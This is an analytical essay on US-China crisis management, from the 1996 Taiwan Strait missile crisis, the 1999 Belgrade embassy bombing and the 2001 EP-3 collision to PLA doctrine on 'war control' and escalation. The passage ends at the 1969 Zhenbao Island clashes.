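Four decades later, trouble began when Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, sought a visa to speak at Cornell University, where he had studied. Secretary of State Warren Christopher had led Beijing to believe that Lee would not get one, but in May 1995 President Bill Clinton gave in to pressure from Congress and let him come. No president of Taiwan had visited the United States since Washington switched recognition to Beijing in 1979. At Cornell in June, Lee gave a speech about Taiwan's democracy and future that Beijing found provocative.

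Clinton saw the visa largely as a matter of domestic politics, while Beijing saw it as a broken promise and a major change of policy. Chinese participants at the 2004 meeting told Swaine that relations were already so bad that their leaders concluded Washington was testing how much China would tolerate, though Swaine thinks this conclusion was wrong.

China held military exercises in the East China Sea and the Taiwan Strait in July and August, and Washington said little. An American analyst told Wu that the administration may have been annoyed with Taiwan for pushing so hard for the visit, and may have thought the exercises would teach it a useful lesson. If so, Chinese leaders could reasonably have thought that Washington would tolerate more exercises.

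Chinese leaders went further in March 1996, before Taiwan's first direct presidential election, and fired ballistic missiles into the sea near the ports of Keelung and Kaohsiung. They hoped to reduce support for Lee and to warn foreign governments, especially the American government, against helping Taiwan's separatists. Swaine reports that, according to Niu Jun's chapter, Chinese leaders wanted a "powerful response" that would make Washington take the issue seriously. They also meant to keep the crisis small by avoiding a direct attack on Taiwan or a clash with American forces.

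Washington responded with both talks and a naval deployment. On 8 March Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, spent a day with Liu Huaqiu, a senior Chinese diplomat, and told him about Clinton's plans to improve relations with China. The administration then sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan, in what Wu calls the largest American naval deployment in the Pacific since the Vietnam War. American officials called the deployment "precautionary" and assured Beijing that the ships would stay out of the strait. They also told Taiwan it could count on American support but should avoid provocations. Under this pressure, Taiwan postponed a live-fire exercise on Matsu, one of the islands near the Chinese coast.

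Much of this was good crisis management by the eight rules. Washington talked to Beijing directly, kept its aims limited and restrained its partner. The carrier deployment is harder to reconcile with the rules, because China had fired missiles into open water at locations it announced beforehand, and two carrier groups were considerably more than a response in kind. Even the Swaine essay that credits American leaders with caution calls the deployment a significant escalation.

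Washington believed it was showing restraint with the ships too. The second carrier group never approached Taiwan, apparently because the administration did not want to severely damage relations with China. American leaders often seem to assume that they can adjust military pressure this finely and that the other side will notice. Swaine says it is unclear whether Beijing noticed. Chinese participants in 2004 remembered two carrier groups and considered them excessive. Beijing seems to have understood the promise to stay out of the strait more clearly, since Wu heard about it from a senior Chinese officer.

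This kind of signal failed badly in a later simulation described in the Quincy Institute's 2024 paper. The American players moved a carrier away from the centre of a crisis to calm it. The Chinese players thought the Americans were taking the ship out of range of Chinese missiles while keeping its aircraft close enough to attack. This reading made good military sense, but it completely surprised the Americans.

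### Who won in 1996

China reacted to the carriers mainly with words, and the crisis ended without a clash. Many outside observers thought the carriers had forced Beijing to cut its exercises short, but many Chinese say the exercises went ahead as planned. Some American participants at the 2004 meeting gave some support to the Chinese account, saying that China's leaders apparently never reconsidered the military's plan once they had approved it. If so, the carriers probably changed little about the exercises, though they may have discouraged anything more ambitious. Lee won the election easily, so the missiles failed in one of their main purposes.

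William Perry, the defence secretary, later wrote that the administration had expected the crisis to end peacefully anyway. In his view, Beijing had misunderstood how seriously Washington took unprovoked military action against Taiwan, and the carriers "straightened out the misunderstanding". But Wu argues from the same passage that if Washington did not expect a war, it sent the carriers more to display American power than to prevent one.

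The two arguments are partly compatible, because Perry was thinking about the next crisis as well as the current one. But the deployment also had an effect Washington had not intended. The Chinese military sped up its preparations for a war over Taiwan and set out to acquire the means to keep American forces away. Washington sold Taiwan more arms and strengthened its security cooperation with Japan. China would probably have modernised its forces anyway, since its economy was growing fast and the 1991 Gulf War had shown its officers how far behind they were, but the carriers made the task more urgent and gave them a specific opponent to plan for.

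### Winning at tolerable risk

According to Swaine, Xia Liping argues that Washington tries to win even against a nuclear power, by settling the crisis on American terms without having to use force. The carrier deployment of March 1996 fits that description fairly well. Other Chinese analysts go further and say that the United States has sometimes started or manipulated crises to preserve its dominance.

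American leaders would reply that they see crises as unwelcome events that other governments force on them. They believe they act cautiously, negotiate, and look for a settlement that benefits both sides if one is available. Swaine finds little evidence that American leaders have deliberately created a serious crisis for political or strategic gain, which counts against the more extreme Chinese charge. Xia's argument is about what Washington does once a crisis has begun, so Swaine's finding doesn't refute it.

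During the Vietnam War, the United States accepted a serious limit on how it could fight in order to avoid a war with China. By the end of 1965, American leaders and intelligence analysts agreed that a ground invasion of North Vietnam would very likely bring China into the war. Washington ruled out an invasion and forbade pilots to chase enemy aircraft into Chinese airspace, even though China was much the weaker power and had only recently tested its first nuclear weapon. Washington also compromised in 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided. It at first refused to express any regret, but eventually said that it was "very sorry" for the loss of the Chinese pilot.

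Xia's description is also close to the ordinary American idea of crisis management, which leaves room for advancing one's own interests. The disagreement is over how much Washington demands before it settles. Its demands have varied a lot, and American leaders have usually been most careful when they thought the other side could and would fight back.

American officials often combine pressure with direct talks, reassurance and tight control of their forces. The usual account is right that they value these three procedures, all of which they used in 1996, but wrong to suggest that they use them instead of pressure. They also tend to see a large early deployment as part of managing the crisis. According to the Quincy Institute's 2026 manual, the American military's preference for moving important forces into position quickly is one of the habits that can obscure a signal of limited intentions.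 The manual also reports that Chinese leaders tend to see American force movements as the most credible signal in a crisis, and may give less weight to what American diplomats tell them.

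## Principled firmness in Chinese crisis behaviour

In 1999 and 2001, Chinese leaders refused to settle until American officials had said certain words, though they may discount much of what American diplomats tell them in a crisis. Both times they first decided that the United States had done wrong and demanded that it accept responsibility, then bargained over practical terms. People usually mean this sequence when they say that China stands firm on principle.

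Swaine finds that Chinese leaders have had a strong impulse to judge the event that starts a crisis as right or wrong, fair or unfair. They most often appeal to the principles of sovereignty and territorial integrity, which they associate with national dignity and recovery from past humiliation. In past crises they often concluded that they had to act because the other side was bullying China or would not listen to its warnings. A government that thinks this way may find it hard to compromise, since that would mean making concessions to a side it believes has done wrong.

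Chinese specialists think this picture gives principle too much weight. One told the 2004 meeting in Beijing that moral principles "neither exist in isolation nor automatically outweigh other considerations". The best-known Chinese rule on how to conduct a struggle partly supports this view, because only one of its three clauses is about being in the right.

### Youli, youli, youjie

The rule is *youli, youli, youjie*, "on just grounds, to our advantage, and with restraint". The first two words sound almost alike but have different second characters, one meaning reason and the other benefit. Swaine explains the clauses roughly as follows:

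- On just grounds: never attack first, but always answer an attack. A government that follows this clause has to establish that the other side started the trouble, which is one reason for dealing with responsibility before anything else.
- To our advantage: fight only when sure of winning, unless not fighting would be worse. Keep the aims within one's strength, exploit divisions among opponents, and stop once the aims have been achieved.
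- With restraint: do not get carried away by success, because each struggle is temporary.

Mao set out the rule in March 1940, during the war against Japan, to advise the Communists on dealing with the Nationalists, who were their partners in that war but also their rivals for power. The Communists had to resist Nationalist attacks without wrecking the alliance. China was in a similar position in 1999 and 2001, when it quarrelled with the United States but needed to preserve the relationship.

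Chinese scholars also apply the maxim to China's wars in Korea, with India in 1962 and with Vietnam in 1979. In their view, as Swaine reports it, each of these crises went through four phases:

1. China responded diplomatically to a sudden event.
2. Its leaders studied the situation further and decided what would make them use force.
3. They warned the opponent and prepared their troops.
4. When the opponent ignored the warnings, they took military action, usually according to the original plan.

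Scholars worked out this scheme after the events, and it suits a government that describes all three wars as defensive. A government can easily satisfy the first clause when it judges its own case. China invaded Vietnam in 1979 after Vietnam attacked Cambodia, yet Zhang Tuosheng calls the war a "self-defense counterattack" in *Research on China's Behavior in International Military Security Crises*. Many American scholars think China has often been the first to threaten or use force, because its leaders found this politically and psychologically effective.

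### The warnings of 1950

Korea is the most important test of the third phase, in which China warns its opponent. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, and American forces entered the war within days. Zhang says that Chinese leaders then sent troops to the Korean border in case China had to fight, while using diplomacy to try to calm the situation and stay out of the war. They chose as their red line the 38th parallel, which had divided the two Koreas before the invasion.

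The warnings came as American-led forces approached that line. On 30 September, Premier Zhou Enlai said in a speech that the Chinese people would not stand by while imperialists invaded a neighbour. Shortly after midnight on 3 October, he called in K. M. Panikkar, the Indian ambassador, and told him that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel. South Korean troops had already crossed, but Zhou made clear he meant the Americans. American troops crossed in force within a week, and on 19 October Chinese troops began secretly crossing the Yalu River into Korea.

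Zhou's choice of messenger was part of the problem. Washington received the warning orally and secondhand, and according to Swaine, neither Secretary of State Dean Acheson nor Assistant Secretary Dean Rusk considered Panikkar credible. Truman later wrote that he had suspected the warning was an attempt to influence a coming United Nations vote on Korea.

The warning also contradicted what American leaders believed. They thought China was too busy recovering from its civil war to take on a vastly superior military. They assumed Moscow controlled Beijing, and Moscow showed no sign of wanting to intervene. They had told Beijing publicly that they did not intend to attack China, so they saw no reason for it to feel threatened. Their intelligence on the Chinese forces near the border was too poor to correct these beliefs.

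Chinese secrecy made the warning even easier to dismiss. Beijing apparently avoided open military signals because it wanted to keep the advantage of surprise and gather a superior force at the enemy's weak point. This made sense under the second clause of the maxim, which tells a government to fight only when it expects to win. But a threat is much more convincing when the opponent can see the troops who will carry it out, so hiding its preparations made it more likely that China would have to fight.

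The warning also came late. In the last days of September, Washington had authorised General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, to operate north of the parallel. Stopping on 3 October would have meant reversing that decision in the middle of a successful advance, while the Republican right accused Truman of being soft on communism. Even a trusted envoy might not have persuaded him to stop.

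It is also hard to know whether a halt would have kept China out. Some American analysts think Chinese warnings in general serve mainly to prepare the ground for an attack, while Chinese participants at the 2004 meeting insisted that such warnings are usually meant to calm a crisis. Swaine finds some truth in both views and says the record does not show how far Beijing meant its warnings as serious ultimatums.

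China did better in 1965, when it again had to warn Washington through third parties, this time the American writer Edgar Snow, President Ayub Khan of Pakistan and the British chargé d'affaires. The messages were quite specific. As Zhang summarises them, China would not provoke a war with the United States or send troops to South Vietnam. If the Americans limited themselves to air and naval operations against the North, Chinese forces there would only provide support. But China warned that American ground forces must not cross the 17th parallel, which divided the two Vietnams, and Washington never sent them across.

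The clearer wording may have helped, but so did the memory of Korea. Allen Whiting, who wrote the American chapter on both wars for the joint volume, thinks that without that memory Washington could easily have invaded North Vietnam. If he is right, Americans heeded China's warnings in 1965 largely because China had carried out its threat in 1950.

### The embassy bombing of 1999

Chinese leaders used principle to justify fighting in Korea. In 1999 they had to respond to a bombing by a government they did not want to fight. Just before midnight on 7 May (early on 8 May in Beijing), the US Air Force dropped five 2,000-pound guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 staff. Washington said its planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply agency but had the wrong location for it.

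Few people in Beijing believed this. Relations were already poor, partly because President Bill Clinton had turned down Premier Zhu Rongji's offer on joining the World Trade Organization only a month earlier. When China's leaders met on the morning of 8 May, they thought the attack was deliberate. They suspected "rogue elements" in the American military and intelligence services, according to Wu Baiyi, who wrote the Chinese chapter on the bombing. Wu says the attack had cut communications with the embassy and intelligence agencies could not give the leaders a full report in time, so they had very little information. They nevertheless decided at that meeting what they would require of Washington.

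American officials began apologising the same day. Wu lists five responses in about two days:

- The ambassador in Beijing, James Sasser, apologised to the Foreign Ministry for a "terrible mistake".
- The director of the CIA and the secretary of defense explained the targeting error in a joint statement and said they deeply regretted the casualties.
- Clinton told reporters in Oklahoma that the bombing was a "tragic mistake" and offered regrets and condolences. He refused to call it barbaric and used the word instead for the policies of the Yugoslav leader, Slobodan Milosevic.
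- Secretary of State Madeleine Albright took a letter of regret to the Chinese embassy in Washington. In the same letter she defended the air war and accused Beijing of siding with Milosevic.
- On 9 May, Clinton sent President Jiang Zemin a letter with his "apologies and sincere condolences".

According to Wu, the American statements did not satisfy Beijing because the Chinese word for an apology is more formal than "regret" and implies that the speaker accepts responsibility. Remarks to reporters did not meet that standard. Most of the statements also combined sympathy with an explanation of the error or a defence of the war. American officials considered the explanation essential because it showed that nobody had meant to hit the embassy, but to Chinese leaders it sounded like an excuse from people who had not yet admitted what they had done.

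On the afternoon of 10 May, Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan gave Sasser four demands. The United States had to apologise openly and officially to the Chinese government, the Chinese people and the victims' relatives. It also had to investigate the attack thoroughly, publish the detailed results promptly, and severely punish those responsible. Clinton met the first demand publicly that day, saying at the White House, "I apologize, I regret this." The American missions in China lowered their flags on 12 May, and the next day Clinton signed a book of condolence in front of the Chinese ambassador. He and Jiang finally spoke by telephone on 14 May.

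By then the protests were over. The government had allowed them from the start but tried to control them. Officials took students to the American missions by bus, partly to keep them from marching through the streets and attracting laid-off workers with complaints of their own. Even so, the crowds grew faster than the leaders expected. They badly damaged the embassy in Beijing and burned the consul general's residence in Chengdu, in the south-west. On the evening of 9 May, Vice President Hu Jintao praised the protesters' patriotism on television, told them to obey the law and promised to protect foreigners. From 10 May the police in Beijing admitted only groups with written permission, and universities persuaded students to return to class. The demonstrations ended on 12 May.

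Kurt Campbell, then at the Pentagon, says in the American chapter that Beijing's reasons for allowing the protests are not entirely clear. He thinks Beijing may have wanted to show Washington how volatile the situation was, or to show its own people that it shared their anger. He and Wu Baiyi agree that the government stopped the protests because it feared lasting damage to relations with Washington and that the crowds might turn on the government itself.

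Jiang was exaggerating when he said that the outrage of 1.2 billion people was "beyond any possible containment". The government was partly responsible for the public anger that limited its choices. Chinese media did not report Albright's and Clinton's apologies until 11 May, so most Chinese did not know of them during the worst days of the protests. Wu thinks the government probably held the apologies back because it found them inadequate.

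The other demands took much longer, and Beijing got less. In June the American envoy Thomas Pickering explained in Beijing how the planners had made their mistake, and the Chinese government rejected the explanation. In July Washington agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. In December it agreed to pay $28 million for the embassy, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage to American diplomatic buildings. In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, a much lighter response than the severe punishment Tang had demanded. China never accepted the American account of the bombing, but it did not press much further.

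Campbell says the American response was slow because senior officials were busy with the war, NATO rules limited what they could release, and the Pentagon was reluctant to share information even with the rest of the government. He thinks Chinese officials may have mistaken this disorder for something more sinister. Goldstein complained that contributors to *Managing Sino-American Crises* defended their own side, but Campbell criticises his former department freely.

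### The EP-3 collision of 2001

On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese F-8 fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, was lost with his aircraft. The damaged EP-3 landed without permission at a military airfield on Hainan Island, and China detained the plane's 24 crew members.

Each government had a grievance before the collision. In May 2000, Chinese officers complained that American planes were flying too close to the Chinese coast, and American officers replied that the planes were in international airspace. In the second half of the year, according to Wu, the planes were flying four or five times a week about 50 miles off the coast. From December, Chinese pilots intercepted them more aggressively, and Washington protested twice. Neither side changed what it was doing, and each could later say that it had warned the other.

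The American military's Pacific Command made the first public statement. It asked China to respect the integrity of the aircraft, look after the crew, help with any repairs and return the aircraft and crew immediately, but expressed no regret about the missing pilot. Admiral Dennis Blair, who led the command, explains in his chapter that officials felt they had to say something quickly, before leaks and rumours led to charges of a cover-up. Wu thinks the statement ended any chance of settling the matter quietly and sounded arrogant in Beijing.

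That evening Zhou Wenzhong, an assistant foreign minister, met the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, who as an admiral had argued against sending carriers through the Taiwan Strait in 1996. Zhou said that the American plane had caused the collision by turning suddenly and that the United States was fully responsible. Prueher disagreed and asked to see the crew and examine the aircraft as soon as possible. Zhou told him the crew were safe but refused access for the time being. A day later Zhou demanded an apology and promised that American officials could see the crew on the evening of 3 April.

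Prueher wanted the American crew back and thought any discussion of causes could wait until both sides knew the facts. In Zhou's view, the crew could not be treated as ordinary travellers in distress, because their spy plane had come down on a Chinese base after an encounter that killed a Chinese pilot. Both positions were reasonable, but each government took the other's delay as a sign of bad faith.

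The presidents then made the crisis worse. On 2 April, George W. Bush said publicly that he was "troubled by the lack of a timely Chinese response", and the Pentagon kept three destroyers near Hainan. Jiang answered on 3 April by demanding that Washington accept full responsibility, apologise and stop all surveillance flights near the Chinese coast. Bush replied the same day that the affair could damage relations if the crew did not come home.

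Both governments also began to step back on 3 April. The White House withdrew the destroyers and put the State Department in charge. The Chinese leadership adopted guidelines for a solution, which Wu describes from a Chinese chapter and his own interview with a senior diplomat. The guidelines called for a resolute struggle to protect China's sovereignty and dignity, but also for "reason, advantage, and restraint" and an early settlement. The quoted phrase is plainly another translation of the old maxim. The leaders also separated the issues. Under the formula *ni daoqian, wo fang ren* ("you apologise, we release the people"), the crew could go if Washington apologised, and the two sides would deal with the aircraft, the flights and compensation later.

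On 4 April, Secretary of State Colin Powell expressed regret for the loss of the pilot, and Bush did the same the next day. Prueher and Zhou then agreed on a sequence of five steps:

1. Chinese newspapers would print the paragraph from a letter by Powell in which he expressed regret.
2. Prueher would write an official letter.
3. China would release the crew.
4. The two sides would meet to discuss how to prevent another accident.
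5. China would return the aircraft.

Washington had agreed that the acknowledgement would come before the release, as the Chinese wanted, but it had not accepted their account of what happened. The talks of 6 to 9 April were mostly about wording. The Chinese negotiators wanted an apology for the pilot's death and for the landing. The Americans would not apologise for anything connected with the collision, but over several rounds they moved from "regret" to "sorry" and then to "very sorry".

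In his letter of 11 April, Prueher asked Tang to tell the Chinese people and Wang Wei's family that the Americans were "very sorry" for their loss. He also wrote that they were "very sorry" that the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. He did not say that the American crew had caused the collision or that the flight had been wrong.

China's official media translated "very sorry" as *shenbiao qianyi*, to express deep apology. This is much stronger than *yihan*, the usual diplomatic word for regret, but it is not *daoqian*, the word in China's own formula, which implies admitting fault. Chinese readers could easily take the letter as an apology, and some state newspapers called it one. Powell told Americans that there had been nothing to apologise for. The crew left Hainan on 12 April, after 11 days.

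Returning the aircraft took nearly three months more. The Defense Department now led the American side and took a harder line than the State Department had, which made the talks more difficult. China would not let the plane fly home, so American technicians took it apart, and a chartered Russian cargo plane carried the last pieces away on 3 July. China asked for $1 million to cover its costs, and Washington offered about $34,500, which Beijing refused. American surveillance flights had resumed on 7 May.

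### Whether principle prevents compromise

In a commitment trap, a leader's public stand makes any retreat look weak. Something like this happened on 2 and 3 April 2001. Wu argues that Bush's public statement forced Jiang to answer in person, and that Jiang then demanded more than the Foreign Ministry had. Jiang treated the apology as a matter of national dignity. A senior Chinese officer told Wu that Jiang had said, "One should not bow his noble head".

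Chinese leaders avoided the worst of the trap because they could control much of what their public heard. After their experience in 1999, they did not allow students to demonstrate over the collision. On 3 April the party's propaganda department issued guidelines for press coverage, and newspapers expressed the public's anger while advising readers to strengthen China through hard work. American officials were also careful, and avoided calling the crew hostages because they feared the public would compare the case with the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979–81.

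The maxim may also help leaders to compromise. Swaine reports that Wang Jisi, a leading Chinese specialist on the United States, argues in his chapter that the Chinese government has used parts of the maxim to justify compromise in recent confrontations with Washington. A leader who settles for less than he demanded could tell his colleagues that the first clause required a struggle and the third required him to end it. The wording of the guidelines in 2001 and the outcome both fit Wang's argument well, since Beijing reduced its three conditions to one and then accepted a weaker form of that one.

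It is harder to tell whether the maxim caused the compromise, because leaders who had already decided to protect relations with Washington could have quoted it to make the compromise look respectable. The maxim can also be used to justify holding out, since it does not define how much advantage is enough. It is probably most useful to Chinese leaders who want to settle and need to explain that choice to others who do not.

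Swaine notes that American leaders, too, have at times justified their behaviour in crises by appealing to absolute principles such as justice, democracy and freedom from oppression. In her letter after the embassy bombing, Albright wrote that NATO could not let ethnic cleansing "go unchecked". This may have been right, but it was a strange thing to put in a letter of regret. In 2001, Washington insisted on its right to fly surveillance missions off China and never gave way, and it was as firm about this as Beijing was about the apology. It also told the Chinese not to board the EP-3, on the grounds that the plane had sovereign immunity. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, found the law uncertain on whether a military plane in distress has such immunity after landing abroad.

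The two positions turned out to be compatible, because Beijing cared most about an acknowledgement and Washington about keeping its freedom to fly. Prueher could offer words that Beijing was able to call an apology, and he did not have to limit any American missions. Beijing's firmness on principle slowed the settlement and kept 24 people in detention longer than necessary, but it also made fairly clear to American negotiators what Beijing would require.

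This would be much harder in a dispute over control of territory. The two governments have used ambiguous wording even on Taiwan, but they agreed on it in calm conditions, when nobody had to withdraw troops or ships. In the English text of the 1979 communiqué that established diplomatic relations, Washington "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, while the Chinese text uses *chengren*, which is closer to "recognises". Neither the bombing nor the collision brought the two countries close to war, and in both the United States had done something for which it could express sorrow. These two cases do not show whether Beijing is as firm when it is not the injured party.

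### Wu's comparison and his advice

Wu concludes from these cases that China sometimes cares more about symbolic gestures than about substance. After the bombing, the public apology and the lowered flags did more to calm Chinese anger than the investigation and the money. He contrasts this with American "utilitarianism", citing a 2004 Chinese journal article for the idea. He also thinks that Washington, as the stronger power, was insensitive to how its actions would look in Beijing. It treated the bombing, which had destroyed an embassy, as one more targeting error in a war, and the EP-3's mission, which had ended in a Chinese pilot's death, as routine.

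The contrast is useful but a little too neat. A demand for an apology can also serve practical ends. It gives a government something to show its own people, and it puts the other side on record as the party that should be more careful next time. The Americans also cared about symbols, since they spent four days arguing over whether to say "sorry" or "very sorry".

Wu offers eight guidelines for the next collision between ships or planes. The two governments should make contact at once and avoid publishing their own versions of the cause. If they have to tell the press something, they should say what happened but not how. Humanitarian matters should not wait for the investigation. The governments should make any demands through private channels, without ultimatums. The foreign minister and the secretary of state should talk by telephone early, and the two presidents should step in if the talks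 stall. Neither military should run the negotiations. If one side applies pressure, it should choose reversible measures and hint that it will lift them once the crisis is over. Both governments should lead public opinion and keep their officials from making provocative remarks.

Some of this advice would be harder for one side than for the other. Beijing would have to put off its verdict on who was to blame, and Wu says that in 2001 it should have released the crew early and kept only the aircraft. Beijing would have lost most of its leverage by doing so, which is probably why it did not. Washington would have to stop making public demands in the first hours, when reporters and members of Congress are pressing hardest for a statement. Wu thinks the Chinese reaction in 1999 might have been considerably different if Clinton had promptly issued a statement apologising, announcing an investigation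 and offering compensation.

If the two sides cannot agree on the cause, Wu wants them to investigate it together. This is his least realistic suggestion, at least for incidents like these. The Pentagon was unlikely to show Chinese officers how it chose its targets in Belgrade, and the EP-3 was full of secret equipment. If a joint investigation fails, Wu says, the two governments should set aside the question of responsibility and negotiate a solution. They did roughly that in April 2001. Once the talks on the letter began, the Chinese side stopped concentrating on who had caused the collision. Wu suspects that it had begun to doubt its own military's account.

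## Chinese military ideas about controlling escalation

Diplomats settled the disputes of 1999 and 2001, in which neither government expected a war. The Chinese military, the PLA, has its own theory for crises in which fighting is likely or has begun. Its central idea is war control (*zhanzheng kongzhi*), the closest Chinese concept to what Americans call escalation control. The PLA's official encyclopedia of 2007, quoted in Kaufman and Hartnett's *Managing Conflict* (2016), defines war control as monitoring and limiting a war, including how it starts, how large and intense it becomes, and what it leads to.

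The aim of war control is to keep events from moving faster or further than China can steer them, and to steer them towards China's interests. This usually requires limits on military action, but a commander may also try to control a war by escalating it. The 2015 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, the PLA National Defense University's textbook, lists the aims in order in a passage Santoro quotes in Asia Times. Leaders should first try to prevent war. If it comes anyway, they should keep it from spreading or intensifying, and then limit the damage or win "a major victory at minor cost".

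The PLA's Academy of Military Science publishes a separate series of books under the same title. The 2013 edition has a section on "effective control", a broader version of the idea. The section calls for the armed forces to work with diplomatic, economic, political and cultural agencies under one national plan. This control starts in peacetime, when the government tries to put itself in a strong position for whatever comes later.

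PLA writers divide a conflict into stages, each with its own aim:

| Stage | What it involves | Aim of control |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | A serious clash of interests outside the military domain | Keep it from becoming a military conflict |
| Military crisis | Armed forces are involved and war is possible | Guide it in a favourable direction |
| Armed conflict | Small-scale fighting that PLA writers do not count as war | Keep it from growing into a war |
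| War | Large-scale fighting, either local or total | Take the initiative and win at low cost |

Chinese military writers also give advice on ending a war. Lieutenant General Liu Shenyang, then deputy commander of the Jinan Military Region, wrote in 2014 that a side that has achieved its aims should press the enemy to stop. In a stalemate it should seek a beneficial agreement, and if the war is going badly it should get out with as few losses as it can. The academy's 2013 text says that leaders may have to give up some national interests to end a war, though not "core" ones such as sovereignty and territory. But it also says that prolonging a war can be an important option for the weaker side, so an American president could not assume that China would settle just because it was losing.

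### Why PLA writers think they can steer a war

Their confidence has three main sources. In 1985 Deng Xiaoping judged that the era of total war was over and that China's future wars would be "local", with limited aims and means. PLA writers adopted this assumption, and the texts that Kaufman and Hartnett read hardly discuss total war.

They also believe that crises follow regular patterns, so officers who study the patterns and prepare can stay ahead of events. According to the encyclopedia, whoever understands how crises develop can head off disaster.

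The third source is technology. Better reconnaissance should reduce misjudgements, faster communications should let leaders adjust an operation in time, and precise weapons should do less unintended damage. Some PLA writers recognise that technology can also make escalation harder to control. Three officers at the Shijiazhuang Army Command Academy think high-tech war has become more uncertain because more forces take part on a more complex battlefield. The academy's 2013 authors worry that the speed of high-tech war could carry military operations beyond their political purpose.

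The university's 2020 textbook sorts military crises in five ways, which Santoro lists:

- by cause: traditional crises come from disputes over territory, resources, ethnicity, religion or geopolitics, and non-traditional ones from terrorism, piracy or weapons proliferation;
- by intention: accidental or deliberate;
- by intensity: low and medium crises are "quasi-crises", and high-intensity ones are "quasi-wars";
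- by speed: sudden or gradual;
- by participants: major powers, other countries, or groups.

The third distinction matters most for escalation, because Kaufman and Hartnett could not determine from the texts they studied what would turn a quasi-war into a war.

### What American researchers found

Lonnie Henley's *War Control* (2006) was one of the first American studies of the subject, written when few Chinese works on it were publicly available. Henley found that in the Chinese view good crisis management could include using force and making very visible deployments, so large troop movements and even nuclear mobilisation were likely in any serious crisis, whether or not Beijing meant to attack. He feared that Chinese officers who thought high-tech war was controllable might become more willing to fight one.

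*Dangerous Thresholds*, a RAND Corporation study by Forrest Morgan and colleagues (2008), covered Chinese writings up to 2005 and called them "under-theorized". Morgan's team and Henley both noticed that Chinese authors urged officers to seize the initiative early but did not acknowledge that this might itself escalate a crisis. The Chinese authors also seemed to ignore the chance of an accidental war.

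Kaufman and Hartnett, of the research organisation CNA, read over two dozen PLA texts, most of them published after 2008, but did not cover nuclear war. They found that PLA writers had begun to discuss accidental conflict and were paying much more attention to crises. But hardly any of them asked whether the PLA's own recommended actions could cause the escalation they warned about.

Johnston, writing in the same year, also drew on civilian institutes and his own conversations with Chinese specialists. He found that the American rules of prudence, which Chinese theorists had largely adopted, conflicted with the PLA's ideas about how to use force. PLA writers on deterrence want to create *zaoshi*, or unstoppable momentum, to convince the opponent that it must back down or China will certainly use decisive force. An officer who follows this advice will find it hard to give the opponent time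 to think.

A year later Burgess Laird reported that the Chinese writings had changed little in substance. According to Santoro, Laird thought Chinese analysts treated escalation as an "engineering problem". In 2022 the China Aerospace Studies Institute, part of the US Air Force's university, published an English translation of the 2020 textbook, which made such claims much easier for outsiders to check. Santoro used the textbook and unofficial dialogues for his chapter in the National Bureau of Asian Research's 2023 volume. He concluded that China's approach to military crises is fundamentally different from the American one and that the prospects for cooperation are poor.

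The studies agree on a good deal, but they draw on many of the same kinds of books, and the later studies build on the earlier ones. Their agreement is strong evidence of what PLA authors write but much weaker evidence of what the PLA would do. Santoro's conclusion is also too sweeping. If Johnston is right, specialists in the two countries mostly accept the same rules for talking and bargaining in a crisis, and differ more sharply over how early to use force and what using it will convey.

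### How a move to prevent war can look like preparation for one

PLA writers say that an officer in a quasi-war should stop the crisis from becoming a war and prepare to win if it does. Any sensible military would want to do both, but the same deployment can serve both purposes, and the other side cannot tell which one the officer has in mind.

Suppose that a confrontation begins near Taiwan and that neither government wants to fight. It could then develop like this:

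1. Chinese commanders act quickly, because their doctrine teaches that a passive response lets a crisis grow. They raise alert levels and move missiles and ships, both to frighten the other side into stopping and to be ready if it does not.
2. American analysts see the movements they would expect before an attack. As Henley warned, these movements are among the few things they can observe, and they reveal little about China's intentions.
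3. Washington sends ships and aircraft towards the area, also partly to deter and partly to prepare.
4. Chinese commanders see an enemy assembling its forces. The three Shijiazhuang officers name exactly this moment as one of the two best chances to strike, because the enemy is not yet ready. The other comes when there are clear signs of an invasion.

The fourth step is the most dangerous. China officially promises to strike only after an enemy has struck, but PLA writers disagree about what counts as the enemy's first strike. The Shijiazhuang officers keep the promise at the level of strategy but recommend early attacks in the field, a distinction that an American commander under attack would probably not recognize.

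Chinese commanders might also use force without thinking that they had started a war. Liu Xiaoli, a senior colonel at the National Defense University, imagines a case in which a foreign ship in China's exclusive economic zone refuses inspection and a Chinese warship fires warning shots, then "damaging shots" if the ship still resists. Zhao Ziyu and Zhao Jingfang, of the university's crisis management centre, suggest taking limited military action to discover the opponent's bottom line, and fighting a small battle to prevent a large war.

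The university's 2015 textbook ranks eight signals from mild to severe. Johnston lists them as a public statement, weapons preparations, publicised exercises, redeployment, higher alert levels, attacks on information systems, weapons tests combined with disruption of the enemy's movements, and limited attacks. Johnston thinks the fifth and above could be particularly escalatory. The sixth is especially worrying, since it includes cyberattacks. Some PLA writers consider these mild because they kill few people, but an American who knows that the PLA plans to open a war by disrupting enemy networks may conclude that the war has begun.

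Some Chinese authors recognise that military measures can escalate a crisis. Xu Xin and Cheng Xiaodong of the National Defense University warned in 2007 that using the military too lightly or too heavily would make a crisis harder to control, and they advised keeping the two sides' troops apart. The textbook editor Xu Hui lists exercises, mobilisation and troop movements among the responses likely to escalate a crisis, though other PLA authors recommend the same measures as deterrence. Many PLA writers also call for clear communication. Zhao and Zhao agree, but they also want China to conceal part of its intent, which would make its reassurances harder to believe.

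### The border clashes of 1969

China tried something like the "small battle to prevent a large war" against the Soviet Union in 1969, long before PLA academics wrote about war control. Both countries claimed Zhenbao Island, which the Soviets called Damansky, in the Ussuri River on their eastern border. After months of scuffles between patrols, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet border force there on 2 March and killed about 30 men. In a larger battle on 15 March, the Soviets used tanks and rocket artillery.

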